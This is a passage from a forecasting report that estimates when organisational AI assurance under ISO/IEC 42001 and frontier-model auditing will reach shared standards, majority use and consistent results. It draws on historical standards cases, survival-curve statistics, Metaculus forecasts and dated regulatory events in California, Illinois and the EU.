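Except for TLS 1.3, the standards that quickly reached majority use all had someone who could impose them: card companies, browser makers, or the US government as a buyer. TLS 1.3 arrived as an upgrade to software that websites already ran. Organisational assurance has neither advantage. If, for illustration, 5,000 EU firms hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow by 41 per cent a year to reach the 150,000 needed for a majority by the end of 2036, compared with 17 per cent a year for ISO/IEC 27001. Reaching a majority by 2031 would require the number to almost double every year. The number needed would also increase, since more firms are using AI. This forecast puts the probability of majority use at 1 per cent by 2031 and 5 per cent by 2036.

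Majority use is easier to reach in frontier auditing, where it takes only seven audits. After the first text appears, developers need one to three years to undergo audits against it, and a single text has to win more than half of those audits. This forecast assumes a two-year delay and a 60 per cent chance of a single winner, since the Unix split shows how easily a small market can divide. A first text by the end of 2029 has a probability of about 60 per cent, so the probability of majority use by the end of 2031 is 0.60 × 0.60, or about 36 per cent. The same steps give 51 per cent by 2036. Majority use by 2028 would require the text to appear by the end of 2027 and spread within a year, to which this forecast assigns about 5 per cent. If the chance of a single winner were 40 per cent, the 2031 and 2036 figures would drop to 24 and 34 per cent.

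Most developers could therefore be using one standard before a shared text exists. Seven developers could all use the same standard while the bodies behind rival standards keep their own clients and refuse to recognise its results.

The table has no example of a whole assurance scheme with demonstrably consistent results, although its records for information security, service audits, secure products and cryptographic modules add up to 144 years. If one scheme had reached that milestone in that time, the rate would be 0.7 per cent a year, or about 7 per cent over ten years. The true rate could be higher, because almost nobody has run the two-assessor test needed to demonstrate consistency. AI might also make it cheap to have a second assessor work through the same file.

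There are specific reasons for caution with frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology also doubts evaluations because it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. Two assessors chosen by the same client may agree for the wrong reason. However, governments have already written guidance on comparable tests. Because there are arguments on both sides, this forecast gives both fields the same figures of 2, 5 and 10 per cent.

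### The estimates

The table shows this reference's estimates of the probability that each field will have reached each milestone by the end of the year. Figures above 5 per cent are rounded to the nearest 5.

| Milestone | Organisational assurance: 2028 | 2031 | 2036 | Frontier model auditing: 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Reached in 2023 | – | – | 45% | 75% | 85% |
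| Shared text | 15% | 25% | 35% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Majority use | Under 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 35% | 50% |
| Consistent results | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If organisational assurance followed the eight-year precedent of the Common Criteria, counted from the publication of EN 18286, it would have a shared text in 2034. The table gives only a 35 per cent chance of one by 2036, because the forecast also counts the fields that never agreed.

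#### An allowance for fast capability change

These figures don't measure whether a milestone will last. The eight cases that reached a shared text have kept it for a combined total of about 130 years, with one clear loss, when the members of the Common Criteria cut back recognition in 2014. That rate of 0.8 per cent a year is a fair guide for organisational assurance, whose certificates cover management systems, and applying it over ten years barely changes the table.

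This forecast uses a higher rate for frontier auditing, 5 per cent a year, because thresholds and tests go out of date so quickly. That is about six times the historical rate, a multiple based on judgement rather than data. If a milestone has been in place for half the forecast period on average, the chance that it survives is 95 per cent for 2028, 88 per cent for 2031 and 77 per cent for 2036. The chance of having reached a first text is 75 per cent by 2031 and 85 per cent by 2036, but the chance that one exists and still works is about 65 per cent in both years. For 2036, the same adjustment lowers the figure for a shared text from 35 to about 25 per cent, and for majority use from 50 to about 40 per cent. These are cautious estimates, because a field can replace a text that has gone out of date.

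Changes in AI capabilities could also delay the first text. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that policymakers who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait leave society exposed. California's 2025 frontier law addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them. A standards committee may also be tempted to wait for better evidence. This forecast adds no separate delay for that because its 40-month starting point comes from engineers who also argued over whether a design was ready. Expecting more hesitation than that would mean lowering the 2028 figure.

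### How far the results move

The next table shows the results of the shared-text calculation for organisational assurance under different choices. All rows use *k* = 1, so the figures differ from those in the table of estimates.

| Choice | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Clock starts with the NIST framework, January 2023 | 11% | 22% | 35% |
| Clock starts with EN 18286, July 2026 | 0% | 27% | 36% |
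| Only the seven assurance schemes | 17% | 17% | 38% |
| Information security, service audits and CMMC merged into one unfinished field | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| Earliest defensible dates for information security and cryptographic modules | 22% | 44% | 44% |
| Unfinished and abandoned cases left out | 29% | 43% | 57% |
| Unfinished cases treated as finishing today | 20% | 40% | 50% |

Changing the starting date by eleven months nearly halves the 2028 figure, because the NIST start puts AI assurance past 3.5 years, the point at which the card companies agreed, and so leaves one fewer success to count. The 0 per cent in the next row is clearly wrong as a forecast. It is 0 only because none of the eleven cases agreed within two and a half years, and the certificate authorities agreed about a month later.

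The choice of cases affects the forecast less than might be expected. Using only the assurance schemes, which are most like AI assurance, removes two of the quicker agreements but also the Clipper Chip and HTML. Fields are better units than schemes, so the three information security schemes can be merged. This raises the forecast probability of early agreement, because it removes two unfinished cases and a slow success and so gives the fast cases more weight.

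Leaving out the unfinished and abandoned cases raises the 2036 figure by 15 points. This is the least justified choice in the table, and a casual reader of standards history makes it without noticing. The row that treats unfinished cases as finishing today contains a smaller error of the same kind.

Chance adds more uncertainty than any of these choices. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for a survival curve, estimates the standard error of *S* as

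*S* × √(sum of *d*/[*n*(*n* − *d*)]).

For the main calculation, the formula gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points for 2031 and 16 for 2036. The 95 per cent ranges are 2 to 58 per cent for 2031 and 10 to 73 per cent for 2036. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent and a fair sample. Some of the same governments and companies appear in several histories, so the cases are not independent, and the sample includes only cases that were well enough known for someone to write about them.

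Eleven cases are too few to distinguish a probability of 30 per cent from one of 35 per cent, but the figures support coarser comparisons. A first text for frontier auditing is much more likely by 2031 than a shared one, and consistent results are improbable in either field at any of the three dates.

### Published forecasts

No published forecast appears to give dates for the four milestones. The closest are on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates. One question asks whether checks by accredited organisations for globally catastrophic risks will be compulsory for certain AI systems in the United States before 2035. In June 2026, before Illinois enacted its audit law, 34 forecasters put the chance at 45 per cent. On a related question, 167 forecasters put the chance of mandatory AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 at 35 per cent.

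These forecasts are about legal duties, and a government could make evaluation compulsory but let each evaluator use a different method, as may soon happen in Illinois. The Metaculus figures also apply to only one country, while most of the cases in the table crossed borders. They are still a useful check, because a mandate changed the estimated date of the first text by a year. The forecast relies on state laws for that one-year change, as it should if a federal mandate is less likely than not before 2035.

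The forecast on another question appears to conflict with the estimate for majority use, but both could be correct. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The combined forecast for "yes" rose from 60 per cent in October 2025 to 75 per cent in June 2026, so forecasters became more doubtful about outside evaluation as demand for it grew. A single unevaluated model from any frontier developer would settle the question as "yes", even if seven of twelve developers had full audits that year.

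Predictions from people close to the process have been optimistic. MLex's *EU's AI Act standards to be ready* reported an expectation that most of the European standards would be final shortly after the Act's requirements took effect. Measured against the original date of 2 August 2026, that expectation was wrong, as European Parliament Research counted one harmonised standard in October. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois has left about a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure for audits. CMMC had a written standard and more than six years to prepare, but fewer than a hundred firms were authorised when contracts began to require it. Illinois needs far fewer audits, but hardly anyone has done the kind it requires.

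### Events of 2027 and 2028

An estimate already allows for good news, so the absence of good news should lower it. The formula for the first text shows by how much. It puts the chance of a text by the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent. If 1 January 2028 arrives without one, the probability for the end of 2028 becomes

(0.47 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) ≈ 24 per cent,

down from 47. The other changes in the table are judgements, except for the fall after January 2027, which comes from the same formula. All are in terms of the rounded estimates.

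| Date | Event | Would raise an estimate | Would lower an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Accord signatories' deadline for minimum internal standards | They publish common criteria that a company could fail: first text reached, frontier majority use by 2031 from 35% to 60% | Each keeps its own: first text by 2028 from 45% to 40% |
| Early 2027 | Virginia may consider a bill to license AI auditors | The bill accepts auditors registered in California: frontier shared text by 2031 from 20% to 25% | No change |
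| During 2027 | Next ISO Survey, the first to allow a growth rate for ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificates at least double: organisational majority use by 2036 from 5% to 10% | Growth under 40%: from 5% to 2% |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for high-risk uses such as hiring begin | The Commission accepts ISO/IEC 42001 as partial evidence: organisational shared text by 2031 from 25% to 40% | The EU postpones the rules again: from 25% to 20% |
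| 31 December 2027 | Planned start of the new SOC 2 criteria | The AICPA and certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 agree to accept each other's results: organisational shared text reached | No change |
| 1 January 2028 | California's deadline for its agency to act on independent verifiers; Illinois audit duty begins | California publishes criteria that a company could fail: first text reached | No text anywhere: first text by 2028 from 45% to 25%, and by 2031 from 75% to 65% |
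| During 2028 | First Illinois audit reports | Most auditors use the same criteria: frontier majority use by 2031 from 35% to 50% | Each uses its own: from 35% to 20% |

The California deadline is the most informative. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has to act on the selection and regulation of independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, and report its working groups' findings to the legislature. The law allows the agency to appoint verifiers that each use their own metrics and methods. That would meet the deadline without producing a common text, so it should count as bad news in the table.

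The Illinois reports will be the first public evidence of how frontier auditors work. A developer has to publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving its report, so outsiders could compare several audits by early 2029. They would see which criteria each auditor chose and how each interpreted substantial compliance. They could not properly test whether auditors are consistent with one another, because every auditor will have examined a different company.

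Some dated events deserve little weight. The EU's rules for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, but the evidence from the December 2027 date will already be available by then. CMMC reaches full coverage in November 2028 if its timetable holds, but it would count as a finished case of majority use only after assessors had certified more than half of the suppliers in scope. The table omits incidents because they cannot be dated in advance. If one occurs after both a failable draft and an enforcer exist, the full nine-month saving would raise the 2028 estimate for a first text from 45 to roughly 60 per cent.
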